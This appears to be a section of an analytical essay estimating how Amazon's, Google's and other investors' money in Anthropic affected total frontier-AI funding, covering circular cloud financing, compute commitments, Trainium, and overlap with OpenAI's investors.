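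Under the terms the CMA described, Anthropic made AWS its main cloud supplier but could buy compute elsewhere, and Amazon could sell and use other developers' models. Amazon, like Google, had the right to advise Anthropic's managers but had no vote. The agreement therefore left Amazon free to back a rival as soon as one was available.

Amazon said in response to the decision that its investment helped "spur entry and competition in generative AI", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. Amazon was claiming that its money had added a competitor, which is what worries people who want AI development to slow down. It had an obvious reason to tell a competition authority this, but the claim may still be correct.

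### OpenAI in 2023 and in 2026

Amazon and OpenAI signed a nondisclosure agreement on 23 May 2023, four months before Amazon's first investment in Anthropic. GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works* found the date in documents that Amazon filed with US regulators. Companies sign such agreements before sharing confidential plans, so the two were evidently in talks, though not necessarily about an investment.

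OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have limited any deal with Amazon. Microsoft had the right to match any other company's offer to supply OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI could not develop products jointly with third parties. Under those terms, a stake in OpenAI would have brought Amazon little cloud business. Microsoft gave up both restrictions in October 2025, and Amazon announced its investment in OpenAI four months later. That timing suggests that Amazon might have invested earlier without them.

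The other AI developers Amazon could have invested in in 2023 were small. Amazon was already selling access to models from AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, as OODA Loop reported. Adept had raised $350 million that March, according to GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*. That was less than a tenth of the $4 billion Amazon promised Anthropic in September. Amazon could have put a few hundred million dollars into each of several such companies, but it could hardly have put $4 billion into any of them without buying the company outright.

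By 2026 Amazon could also invest in OpenAI. In February it agreed to invest up to $50 billion, as part of a $110 billion round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. The table compares that deal with Amazon's April agreement with Anthropic.

| | OpenAI, February 2026 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| Possible later payments | $35 billion | $20 billion |
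| What triggers them | Amazon's own choice, an undisclosed milestone or a stock market listing | Commercial milestones |
| Trainium capacity | About 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027 | Up to 5 gigawatts |

A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Trainium is Amazon's own AI chip.

The OpenAI contracts are the best evidence of what Amazon wanted from outside developers. On the day Amazon invested, OpenAI agreed to buy $100 billion of AWS services over eight years, on top of an earlier $38 billion. The companies also signed a collaboration agreement, and if it ends, Amazon no longer has to invest the remaining $35 billion. An investor interested only in OpenAI's share price would not need that clause. In the CNBC interview that Amazon quotes, Jassy said he expected a good return, but he first mentioned selling OpenAI's products through Bedrock and having OpenAI use Trainium.

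The later money for Anthropic seems to work similarly. Cape Fear Advisors read Amazon's accounts and found that the money becomes available as Amazon delivers compute to Anthropic.

A cloud company can have competing developers as customers, so Amazon had no need to choose between them. It invested in OpenAI and then increased its stake in Anthropic within two months. This is evidence against the idea that each dollar invested in Anthropic was a dollar less for OpenAI.

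Amazon's contract with OpenAI is another reason to doubt that the money would have added to OpenAI's funding. Amazon can buy its remaining $35 billion of OpenAI shares whenever it likes, although the companies have kept some of the conditions secret. If Anthropic had refused Amazon's $5 billion in April, Amazon could have used the money to buy some of those shares early. OpenAI would have had the cash sooner, but perhaps no more in total, because a milestone or a stock market listing would oblige Amazon to buy the same shares anyway. If neither happens before the commitment expires at the end of 2028, an early purchase would have increased the total OpenAI received.

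Before OpenAI became available, Anthropic was the only leading AI developer among Amazon's large customers. If Anthropic had never existed, Amazon would have needed OpenAI more in the 2026 negotiations and might have offered it better terms or more money. But Amazon already supplied 45% of OpenAI's round, and OpenAI had other investors waiting, so a larger investment from Amazon might only have replaced theirs.

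### A chip in need of a customer

Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, makes Trainium as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's chips. A new AI chip needs at least one large and demanding user. Designing the chip costs about the same whether Amazon installs ten thousand or a million of them. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, so customers have to adapt their code to use Trainium, and few will do so until someone else has shown that the effort is worthwhile. Some faults also appear only when hundreds of thousands of chips work on one model.

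Anthropic became that user. Amazon says Anthropic's engineers talk to Annapurna's almost every day about software details and the design of future chips. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reports that when an analyst asked about the chip in October 2025, Jassy said Rainier was "specific for Anthropic" and that he hoped other customers would use large clusters of the next version, Trainium3.

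Amazon says more than 100,000 customers use Trainium, but almost none can have needed it on this scale. OpenAI was only the second major developer to commit to the chip, and it will not start using its 2 gigawatts until 2027, according to Amazon. GeekWire reported that financial analysts called the commitment a meaningful endorsement while AWS was still trying to prove it could win the largest AI customers. By then, Trainium had been running Claude for some time, which OpenAI presumably took into account.

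Without Anthropic, Trainium would probably have survived as a smaller business. Amazon could have used it to run models for Bedrock's customers, which is easier than training a frontier model, and most of Bedrock's work already runs on Trainium. Amazon would have designed later versions without Anthropic's advice, and OpenAI might have been slower to commit to using the chips. Amazon would also have filled more of its data centres with Nvidia's chips. It was already using them, and in April 2026 it planned to install more than a million.

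Without Anthropic as a demanding customer for its Trainium chips, Amazon might have built a bigger Nova to fill that role, much as Google developed its TPUs largely for its own models. This is the most plausible way in which Anthropic's absence would have led to more in-house work. Jassy said that one reason he put DeSantis in charge of both models and chips was that designing them together has advantages. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Amazon used Ergo to show off a new version of Trainium, on which the model produces 2,200 tokens (pieces of words) a second, about five times its usual speed.

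By late 2026 Trainium no longer depended on one customer. Amazon intends to sell the chip outside its own cloud by the end of 2027 because demand is so strong, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call.

### Estimating the displacement share

Amazon's first $4 billion is the part of its investment most likely to have changed total spending on frontier AI. The figures below are rough guesses about what Amazon would have done if Anthropic had refused the money.

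| Amazon's alternative | Chance | Part of the $4 billion reaching frontier AI | Contribution to the displacement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger in-house programme | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Another outside developer | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Neither | 40% | 10% | 4% |

The first two alternatives each get only a quarter of the money, because Nova was not short of cash and the available start-ups were small. The last row allows for data centres that Amazon would have rented to frontier developers. Together, the rows give a displacement share of 19%.

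Anthropic could probably have replaced some of the $4 billion. Google promised it up to $2 billion within weeks of Amazon's first payment, and Menlo Ventures led a round of about $750 million early the next year. If these and other investors had provided another $2 billion from outside frontier AI, the net addition would be:

**4 × (1 − 0.19) − 2 = $1.2 billion**

If Amazon would have responded to a refusal by building a serious rival to Claude, the displacement share would be higher. At 50%, the net addition falls to zero.

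The second $4 billion was easier to replace, since other investors put $3.5 billion into Anthropic four months after Amazon promised its money. By 2026 Anthropic could have raised Amazon's $10 billion elsewhere within weeks, so that money added about as little as Google's did, provided that Amazon would still have supplied chips. It probably would have, because Anthropic had taken up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium and OpenAI's first orders were still a year away.

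## How much of the cloud and chip companies' money comes back to them?

Anthropic buys much of its compute from companies that own its shares, so part of what they invest returns to them as sales. The estimates for Google and Amazon did not subtract this returning money. In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. The investment can therefore cost the supplier less than the headline figure, in which case forgoing it would have freed less money for Gemini, Nova or a rival developer.

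### Ten dollars, step by step

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 of shares in a developer. The developer spends $8 of that money on the cloud company's compute, which costs the cloud company $5 to provide.

| Step | Cloud company ($) | Developer ($) | Chip makers, builders and power companies ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company buys shares | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| The developer buys compute | +8 | −8 | 0 |
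| The cloud company pays to provide it | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Net cash | −7 | +2 | +5 |

The cloud company gets back $8 of the $10 it invested but spends $5 to deliver what it sold, so it ends up $7 out of pocket. That $7 is the real transfer to the developer, which keeps $2 in cash and receives compute that cost $5 to provide. Only the other $3, the cloud company's profit on the sale, is its own money coming back to it.

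The proportions are realistic. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), so each dollar of sales cost it about 61 cents. Its profit margin on Anthropic is probably lower. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, found that some discounts cloud companies gave their AI partners were significantly larger than certain advertised ones. These discounts reduce the cloud company's profit on the sales and so increase the real transfer to its partner.

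The cost of the investment also depends on whether the cloud company would have made the $8 sale anyway. The investment costs $7 if the developer could not otherwise have afforded the compute and nobody else wanted it. But it costs the full $10 if the developer would have raised the money elsewhere and bought the same compute, or if other customers were waiting for the machines.

Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic may have cost it only about $2.5 billion. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, and providing $4 billion of service would have cost Amazon about $2.5 billion at the cloud business's average costs. By 2026 Anthropic had many other willing investors and Amazon had cloud customers waiting, so each additional dollar invested cost Amazon roughly a dollar. Circular financing therefore lowers the estimate of what Amazon could have spent on other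 AI work in 2023, but hardly changes the estimate for 2026.

### Credits, conditions and free cash

Suppliers can support a developer in three ways that look alike in a headline. The simplest is to give it cloud credits instead of cash. The developer can use credits for compute but not to pay salaries. If it turns them down, the supplier has spare machines to fill but little extra cash to invest elsewhere. Google and Amazon gave Anthropic cash rather than credits.

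Some of that cash came with a commitment from Anthropic to spend money with the investor. FTC staff collected the publicly reported figures for the deals that existed in January 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with it, not counting any commitment attached to the second half of the investment. Google had invested $2.55 billion and was due at least $3 billion from Anthropic, more than it had put in.

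At least one cloud company said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate because different teams handled them. The companies' internal documents weaken that claim. In one, a company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership, and the staff concluded that several companies may see the investments and the spending as linked. The study also covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and the published version blacks out most of the names, so readers often can't tell which documents concern Anthropic.

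A spending condition matters only if it changes what the developer does. In 2023, a promise of $4 billion was large for Anthropic and helped decide whose chips it would use. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would have spent $4 billion in under six weeks. A condition of that size could still steer business toward one supplier, but it would no longer increase how much compute Anthropic bought.

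The clearest example of unconditional cash is the roughly $10 billion that Google paid for shares at the listing, at the same price as the public. The shares that Google and Amazon bought in April 2026 are harder to classify, because each signed a huge compute contract with Anthropic at about the same time.

### What Anthropic owes the three cloud companies

Anthropic's registration statement, as amended on 2 November 2026, gives the minimum Anthropic must pay each cloud company, even if it doesn't use the capacity. The table uses the yearly averages that Sean calculated.

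| Supplier | Minimum ($ billion) | Period | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 16.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11.0 |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | 6.7 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Google's minimum excludes a further order for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

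These sums are several times larger than the investments. Amazon has put $18 billion into Anthropic. If Anthropic spent all of it on Amazon's cloud, it would cover about a sixth of the minimum. Google's $22 billion to $32 billion would cover 18% to 26% of what Anthropic owes it. Customers or other investors must supply the rest.

If the contract earns the average margin of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon would make about $42 billion from it, more than twice what it has invested. The investment therefore looks like a cheap way to win a customer, though Amazon could have earned a similar profit from other customers while it was short of capacity.

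The three minimums make up 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had committed, almost all of it for compute. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, payable through 2045 with about half due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of the total is much less binding than the cloud minimums. Anthropic may pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary, but from early 2027 either side can end those agreements on 90 days' notice.

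### Money that arrives with chips or revenue

Zinner found that Anthropic can draw Amazon's remaining $15 billion in installments of $5 billion, each tied to a milestone for compute capacity. Amazon therefore invests more as Anthropic takes more of its compute, which is a clear example of circular financing.

The rest of Google's money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions in certain compute agreements with other companies. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the revenue targets. A supplier that wanted to prop up a weak customer would not set revenue targets, because they let Google delay the money when revenue falls short. The targets would also make a slump worse, since Anthropic could lose sales and funding at the same time.

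Zinner puts the remainder of Google's promised investment at up to $20 billion, while Rijo, describing the contracts, puts it at $30 billion. The figures would agree if Google, like Amazon, used part of the promised money to buy Series H shares. If so, Google's April payment was separate from its Series H money, and its total investment is closer to $32 billion than $22 billion.

Google has accepted an ownership limit of 14.99% and Amazon one of 12%, although each can waive its own limit. Money that would take an investor over the limit stays in interest-free notes. This has already happened to Amazon, which still holds $6.2 billion of its original $8 billion in notes. The projection that Amazon would own 14.7% after the listing probably counts these notes as shares.

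If the notes are never converted, Amazon can choose to be repaid by subtracting the debt from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. All three cloud companies also pay Anthropic for its models, which they buy for their own use or for their products.

### Microsoft, Nvidia and a longer loop

According to AllMind, when Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion in November 2025, Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Azure's AI servers run largely on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could expect some of its money to come back through Microsoft's chip orders.

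If Microsoft and Nvidia paid in full and Anthropic spent all $15 billion on Azure, the money would cover half of Anthropic's original commitment and a third of the $44.9 billion minimum it later disclosed. Microsoft would receive about $9 in sales for each dollar it promised in 2025. Nvidia's return is less certain because Microsoft might serve Anthropic with chips it had already bought.

The two investors also had different alternatives. Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI by the end of 2024, so it needed a second developer more than it needed additional OpenAI shares. Without Anthropic, it might have spent more on its own models or kept the money. Nvidia sells chips to most frontier developers and gains when any of them grows, so a larger investment in another developer would have served it almost as well. Nvidia's money is therefore more likely than Microsoft's to have displaced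 funding for one of Anthropic's rivals.

### Broadcom's notes

The $42 billion promised by Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, lets Anthropic defer rent on leased equipment. Each quarter, Anthropic can issue Broadcom a note for what it owes instead of paying in cash.

According to Rijo, the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach of certain terms, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent this way at 9%, it would owe about $1.56 billion after five years (2.25% a quarter for 20 quarters). Anthropic holds more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it may never use much of this expensive credit.

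In the worked example, Broadcom would invest nothing at the start, record $8 of rent as a debt owed by Anthropic, and pay $5 for the equipment. It would not recover the $5 until Anthropic repaid the note. Without Anthropic, Broadcom would therefore have had equipment to lease or sell to someone else, and any money it saved by building less equipment, but not $42 billion to invest in OpenAI.

Broadcom has also helped Anthropic borrow from others. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone led the $35 billion financing of the separate company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic. The financing came through a programme that Broadcom set up for AI developers in June 2026 (Broadcom, 2026). Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that company's debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and could lose heavily if Anthropic stopped paying. Campbell and Pau's *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand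 for Its Chips* called the arrangement risky.

The lenders' $35 billion came from outside the cloud and chip companies, although they probably lent it because of Broadcom's guarantee. Broadcom designed the programme for more than 20 gigawatts and named OpenAI as another intended user. Some of these lenders might therefore have financed OpenAI's chips if Anthropic had not needed the money.

### Gains on paper

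The largest numbers in these relationships are changes in the value of investments. Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, with $146.2 billion in notes and $92.5 billion in preferred shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon had paid $18 billion for them, so its gain was about $221 billion. That is about as much as Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, but the gain did not pay for any chips.

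Amazon's accounts imply two different prices for an Anthropic share on the same day: about $79 for those underlying its notes and about $56 for those underlying its preferred shares. This is because Amazon re-estimates the value of the notes every quarter but values the preferred shares at the last price it can observe in a sale. Gains that are counted in profit can also obscure how the business is doing. Amazon's profit fell slightly in the third quarter of 2026 even as its cloud business grew quickly, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic, Xinhua reported.

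Anthropic records the rise in the notes' value as a loss, which came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its operating losses over the same period were about $1.3 billion, based on figures in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Adding Amazon's gain to the money invested in AI, or reading Anthropic's net loss as money it burned, gives a figure that is too high by a factor of ten or more.

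Amazon could turn its gain into cash through a secondary sale, and might then spend the money on data centres or Nova.

### Who would have used the chips?

When a supplier's money comes back as orders for compute, tracing the cash is a poor way to judge what the investment changed. The more important questions are whether the supplier would have built the chips and data centres anyway, and who would otherwise have used them.

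Suppose that without the developer's order, the cloud company would have rented $2 of the example's $5 of compute to rival developers and $1 to banks and shops, and would never have built the other $2. The displacement share for the compute is then 40% (2 divided by 5), and frontier AI gains $3 of compute before anyone else responds.

One cloud company said in a document the FTC obtained that its spending commitment had limited downside, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its AI partner ran out of money. This suggests that much of the capacity built for AI partners would have been useful without them, although a company justifying a large purchase to itself has reason to be optimistic about resale.

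If Anthropic had not taken the Amazon chips available in 2026, other customers would have. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* that Amazon could not meet all its customers' demand that year, even with $220 billion of capital spending. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, according to 鲍. The displacement share depends on how many of those other customers were frontier developers.

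Orders for later years are different, because Amazon can still decide how much to build. Anthropic's minimum equals about 19% of the $578 billion of signed business that Amazon's cloud had not yet delivered. Without it, Amazon would probably have planned fewer data centres for 2030, provided its suppliers could have delivered the chips for the extra ones.

Smaller suppliers depended on Anthropic far more. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the yearly value of each supplier's contract equalled 1.5% of total revenue for Amazon, 39% for the internet company Akamai and about 2,300% for Nscale, a young cloud company. Nscale would surely not have built that much without the contract. A large order can pay for new data centres even if the supplier owns no shares in the customer.

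The SpaceXAI agreements point the other way. They give Anthropic capacity in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, data centres that Elon Musk's xAI built to train its Grok models. At least some of the chips there existed before Anthropic rented them, and a rival developer gave up using them.

The FTC documents also suggest that partnerships affected in-house models. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI after investing in a developer, which implies that the investment replaced in-house work. Another document described partnerships as a bridge until the company's own model became competitive, which implies that the investment gave the company time to develop that model. Microsoft is the most likely source of the "double-spend" remark, since Google and Amazon kept launching models of their own, but the name is blacked out. If the source was Amazon,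 the 19% displacement share estimated for its first $4 billion is probably too low.

### Do the deals inflate demand?

Critics worry that circular deals make demand for AI look larger than it is. In the worked example, the cloud company reports $8 of sales although nobody outside the loop has paid for anything. Shareholders see growing sales and bid up its share price, which helps it raise money and build more. If the developer never finds enough paying customers, the cloud company loses both its investment and its largest customer. Patience (2026) also saw possible conflicts of interest in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, because Amazon and Google both finance Anthropic and sell to it.

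Anthropic's contracts give this worry some support. Most of its customers pay by usage and can leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that, as of June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. That is just over 1% of what Anthropic has committed to spend.

The best reply to the critics is that people outside the loop now pay Anthropic more than it spends on compute. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on compute, so investors' money must have paid for a good part of that compute, and the critics' description was largely accurate. But in the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was $17.0 billion and its compute costs were $9.9 billion.

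Anthropic has also spent surprisingly little of its investors' money. The figures Mowshowitz took from the registration statement imply that it had spent only about $10 billion more than it had earned, counting everything from salaries to chips. Investors' money can therefore have covered little more than $10 billion of its payments to Google and Amazon, however large those payments were by then.

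Some of Anthropic's revenue is not independent of the cloud companies. Patience found that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. The cloud companies are also customers, and Anthropic's published totals do not separate their purchases from everyone else's. But third-quarter revenue could have been almost 42% lower and still covered compute costs, and these two effects seem very unlikely to be that large.

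Anthropic also behaves like a company short of computing capacity. In the third quarter it paid $5.0 billion for compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. Pau's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reported that Anthropic had scrambled to sign deals because it had not expected so much demand for its coding and office tools. A company that bought compute only to please its investors would have no reason to pay extra to get it quickly. Yet Anthropic uses far more compute for research than for serving customers, so the shortage is partly due to its own plans for future models.

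The critics have a stronger case about the years ahead. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew 47% in that quarter, after 144% in the one before, while compute costs grew 77%. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion on its commitments in the twelve months from October 2026. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would bring in $67.8 billion, which wouldn't cover those commitments, let alone staff and other costs. If growth stopped, investors' money would again be paying the suppliers. Between a quarter and a third of that money came from cloud and chip companies, so most of it would be going to them for the first time rather than returning to them.

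## Where would the venture and sovereign money of 2025 and 2026 have gone?

Venture firms, hedge funds, asset managers and state investment funds supplied between $82 billion and $97 billion of Anthropic's Series E to H, the four rounds from March 2025 to May 2026. Apart from three memory-chip makers, whose undisclosed contribution is included in that range, these investors had no products to sell to Anthropic. They could have invested the whole sum elsewhere, and would probably have put about a fifth of it into another frontier developer. Many of the funds also owned OpenAI shares, but buyers who couldn't get Anthropic shares in 2026 often did not buy OpenAI's instead.

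### Investors who backed both companies

Soon after Series H closed, WIRED searched PitchBook's private investment records and found about 90 investors that had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, NDTV reported. They made up 42% of OpenAI's investors and almost a third of Anthropic's, and many had also backed xAI. By September, a New York Times article based on PitchBook's tally, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), put the number at 95 or more.

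These counts are rough. PitchBook includes some investors who bought their shares from employees or earlier backers, which gave the companies no money, and it misses unreported private deals. A fund that invested $5 million also counts the same as one that invested $2 billion.

The lead investors are a better guide, because they usually put in the most. Lightspeed led Series E, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*. Anthropic named three leaders and co-leaders for Series F (Anthropic, 2025), seven for Series G (Anthropic, 2026), and ten for Series H. The table shows which of these investors also joined OpenAI's round of August 2025 (as listed by Fortune, 2025) or March 2026 (as listed by OpenAI, 2026).

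| Investor | Anthropic rounds it led or co-led | OpenAI rounds it joined |
|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed | E, F | None announced |
| ICONIQ | F, G, H | None announced |
| Fidelity | F | August 2025, March 2026 |
| GIC | G, H | None announced |
| Coatue | G, H | August 2025, March 2026 |
| D. E. Shaw Ventures | G | March 2026 (co-lead) |
| Dragoneer | G, H | August 2025 (lead), March 2026 |
| Founders Fund | G | August 2025 |
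| MGX | G | March 2026 (co-lead) |
| Altimeter | H | March 2026 |
| Greenoaks | H | None announced |
| Sequoia | H | August 2025, March 2026 |
| Capital Group | H | None announced |
| D1 | H | August 2025, March 2026 |
| XN | H | None announced |

Nine of the fifteen joined at least one of the two OpenAI rounds, and the other six may have bought OpenAI shares at other times.

Twelve of the investors that Anthropic named in its Series H had joined OpenAI's round two months earlier. Funds that own both companies clearly want a stake in frontier AI, but they did not have to choose between the two, so each dollar they invested in Anthropic was not necessarily a dollar less for OpenAI.

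If Anthropic had refused these funds, their next choice would have depended on how they limit their investments. A fund with a fixed budget for AI developers would have moved the money to OpenAI or xAI, while one that limits how much it puts into any single company might have had no room for more OpenAI shares. Dragoneer may have been close to such a limit, since Fortune reported that its $2.8 billion investment in August 2025 made OpenAI roughly 10% of its funds. It still had some room, however, because it invested in OpenAI again in March 2026.

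Some funds were mainly afraid of missing out on both OpenAI and Anthropic. Karan Mehandru of the venture firm Madrona told the New York Times that few large funds want to say "We missed both". If such a fund already owned OpenAI shares, a refusal from Anthropic would have given it little reason to buy more, while a fund that owned neither would have tried harder to invest in OpenAI. Mascarenhas, in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, compares backing several rival developers to buying an index fund. Investors who took that approach would probably have spread the money over OpenAI, smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, and perhaps other technology companies.

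Venture firms used to avoid backing direct competitors because they saw it as a conflict of interest. When Sound Ventures, an OpenAI investor, wanted to back Anthropic in about 2023, it asked both Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei for permission. Under the old rule, a firm that chose Anthropic gave up investing in OpenAI, so Anthropic's funding could come at OpenAI's expense. By February 2026 both companies were relying on the same pool of investors, according to Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). This overlap grew partly because investors no longer had to choose between the two, though it may also show that the companies were competing for the same money.

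A few firms still backed only one of the two companies. NDTV reported that Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst had invested in Anthropic but not OpenAI, and Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital in OpenAI but not Anthropic. If Menlo stayed out of OpenAI out of loyalty to Anthropic, its money is among the most likely to have gone to OpenAI if Anthropic had not existed. If Menlo thought OpenAI was a poor investment, the money would have gone to other start-ups.

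### Buyers who could not get Anthropic shares

Before the stock market listing, investors who had missed Anthropic's funding rounds could try to buy shares from its employees or early backers. This resale market is close to a test of what happens when Anthropic refuses an investor. Many buyers could not get Anthropic shares, while OpenAI shares were easy to find.

In April 2026, sellers could not find buyers for about $600 million of OpenAI shares, while investors had $2 billion ready to buy Anthropic shares, according to *Investors lost interest in OpenAI shares on the secondary market*, Oninvest's summary of a Bloomberg report. The $2 billion figure came from the founder of a trading platform, who benefits when demand looks strong. But if investors with even a third of that money had seen OpenAI as a close substitute, they could have bought all the OpenAI shares on offer. Most seem to have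 kept their cash or spent it on something else.

OpenAI's shares became easier to sell that summer. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that resale prices valued Anthropic at $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $908 billion, and that almost nobody would sell Anthropic shares. One broker had five buyers for Anthropic for every two for OpenAI that month, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets*. OpenAI's resale price had still risen 20% in three months. Traders attributed the rise mostly to its new models and its coding tool, Codex. Some also thought it made sense for Anthropic's shareholders to buy OpenAI shares as a hedge, since OpenAI was now the cheaper of the two.

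Demand for both companies' shares was therefore growing at the same time, which would be odd if investors were moving a fixed pool of money between them.

Anthropic shares were in very short supply by September. Garfinkle (2026), in *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*, quoted a broker who put demand at three to five times supply. Anthropic was also screening buyers more strictly, while an investor could get into OpenAI with $1 million or less. One fund manager told Garfinkle that OpenAI was "a phenomenal deal", which suggests that disappointed Anthropic buyers had not switched to OpenAI in large enough numbers to raise its price.

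This evidence has limits. Some buyers were probably saving their money for Anthropic's listing, so they didn't need a substitute. The resale market is also tiny next to the funding rounds. The unsold $600 million was 0.5% of what OpenAI raised in March. Resale purchases also give a company no cash, although a weak resale price makes it harder to sell new shares at a high price.

Anthropic's own rounds also attracted more money than it had planned to take. Bloomberg reported on 11 February 2026 that Anthropic expected to raise more than $20 billion in its Series G, and the company announced $30 billion the next day. Microsoft and Nvidia supplied some of that, so venture and sovereign funds may account for only part of the increase. By April Anthropic was resisting further offers at twice the Series G valuation, so it could easily have replaced any one fund.

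### How many more shares would OpenAI have sold?

Money that Anthropic refused could have reached OpenAI only if OpenAI was willing to sell more shares. Most of the $122 billion in OpenAI's March 2026 round came from Amazon, which committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank, which committed $30 billion each, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Explosive Growth Fuels Record-Breaking $122B Investment Round* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported that only about $10 billion came from venture investors. Between February and May, financial investors put $65 billion to $80 billion into Anthropic, six to eight times as much.

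OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that investors had offered more than the company wanted, according to a Financial Times article reprinted as The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026). If so, OpenAI would have had to enlarge its round to accept money from funds that Anthropic had turned away. It might well have done so, given how much compute it had promised to buy.

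Friar was answering critics, though, and other investors were less keen. One who had backed both companies told the newspaper that investing in OpenAI's latest round made sense only if OpenAI would go public at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. That was hard to justify when Anthropic's last valuation was $380 billion. Without Anthropic as a cheaper alternative, this investor might have put more into OpenAI. OpenAI also raised $3 billion from individuals through banks for the first time. The company presented this as a way to broaden its ownership, but a company might also do this when it wants more money than institutions will give.

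OpenAI wanted more money by the autumn. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* that it had raised $11 billion by early November. The round was still open in December. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "the biggest loser" from Anthropic's listing.

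In November, OpenAI was $19 billion short of its original target. If funds' investments in Anthropic's Series E to H caused the entire shortfall, the displacement share through this route would be 20% to 23%. That attributes too much of the shortfall to those investments, because OpenAI had other problems. It lost $13.5 billion from its operations in one quarter, and it had told investors to expect annualised revenue nearly $20 billion lower than it had indicated a month before. AI shares were also falling. Anthropic's listing, which came while OpenAI was looking for money, is a likelier cause than rounds that had closed by May.

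The shortfall could also understate displacement. If investors had still had $65 billion to $80 billion to place between February and May, OpenAI might have raised a larger round in the spring, when its prospects looked better, and xAI might have taken some of the rest.

### Were the investors new to venture capital?

OpenAI and Anthropic took 43% of the money start-ups raised worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *警惕OpenAI，成为AI产业下一个“大雷* (2026). If that figure covers the full $122 billion that OpenAI announced and the $95 billion of Anthropic's Series G and H, start-ups raised about $505 billion in total (217 divided by 0.43). All other start-ups, in AI or outside it, would then have raised about $288 billion. Financial investors' money for Anthropic would be between 13% and 16% of all start-up funding.

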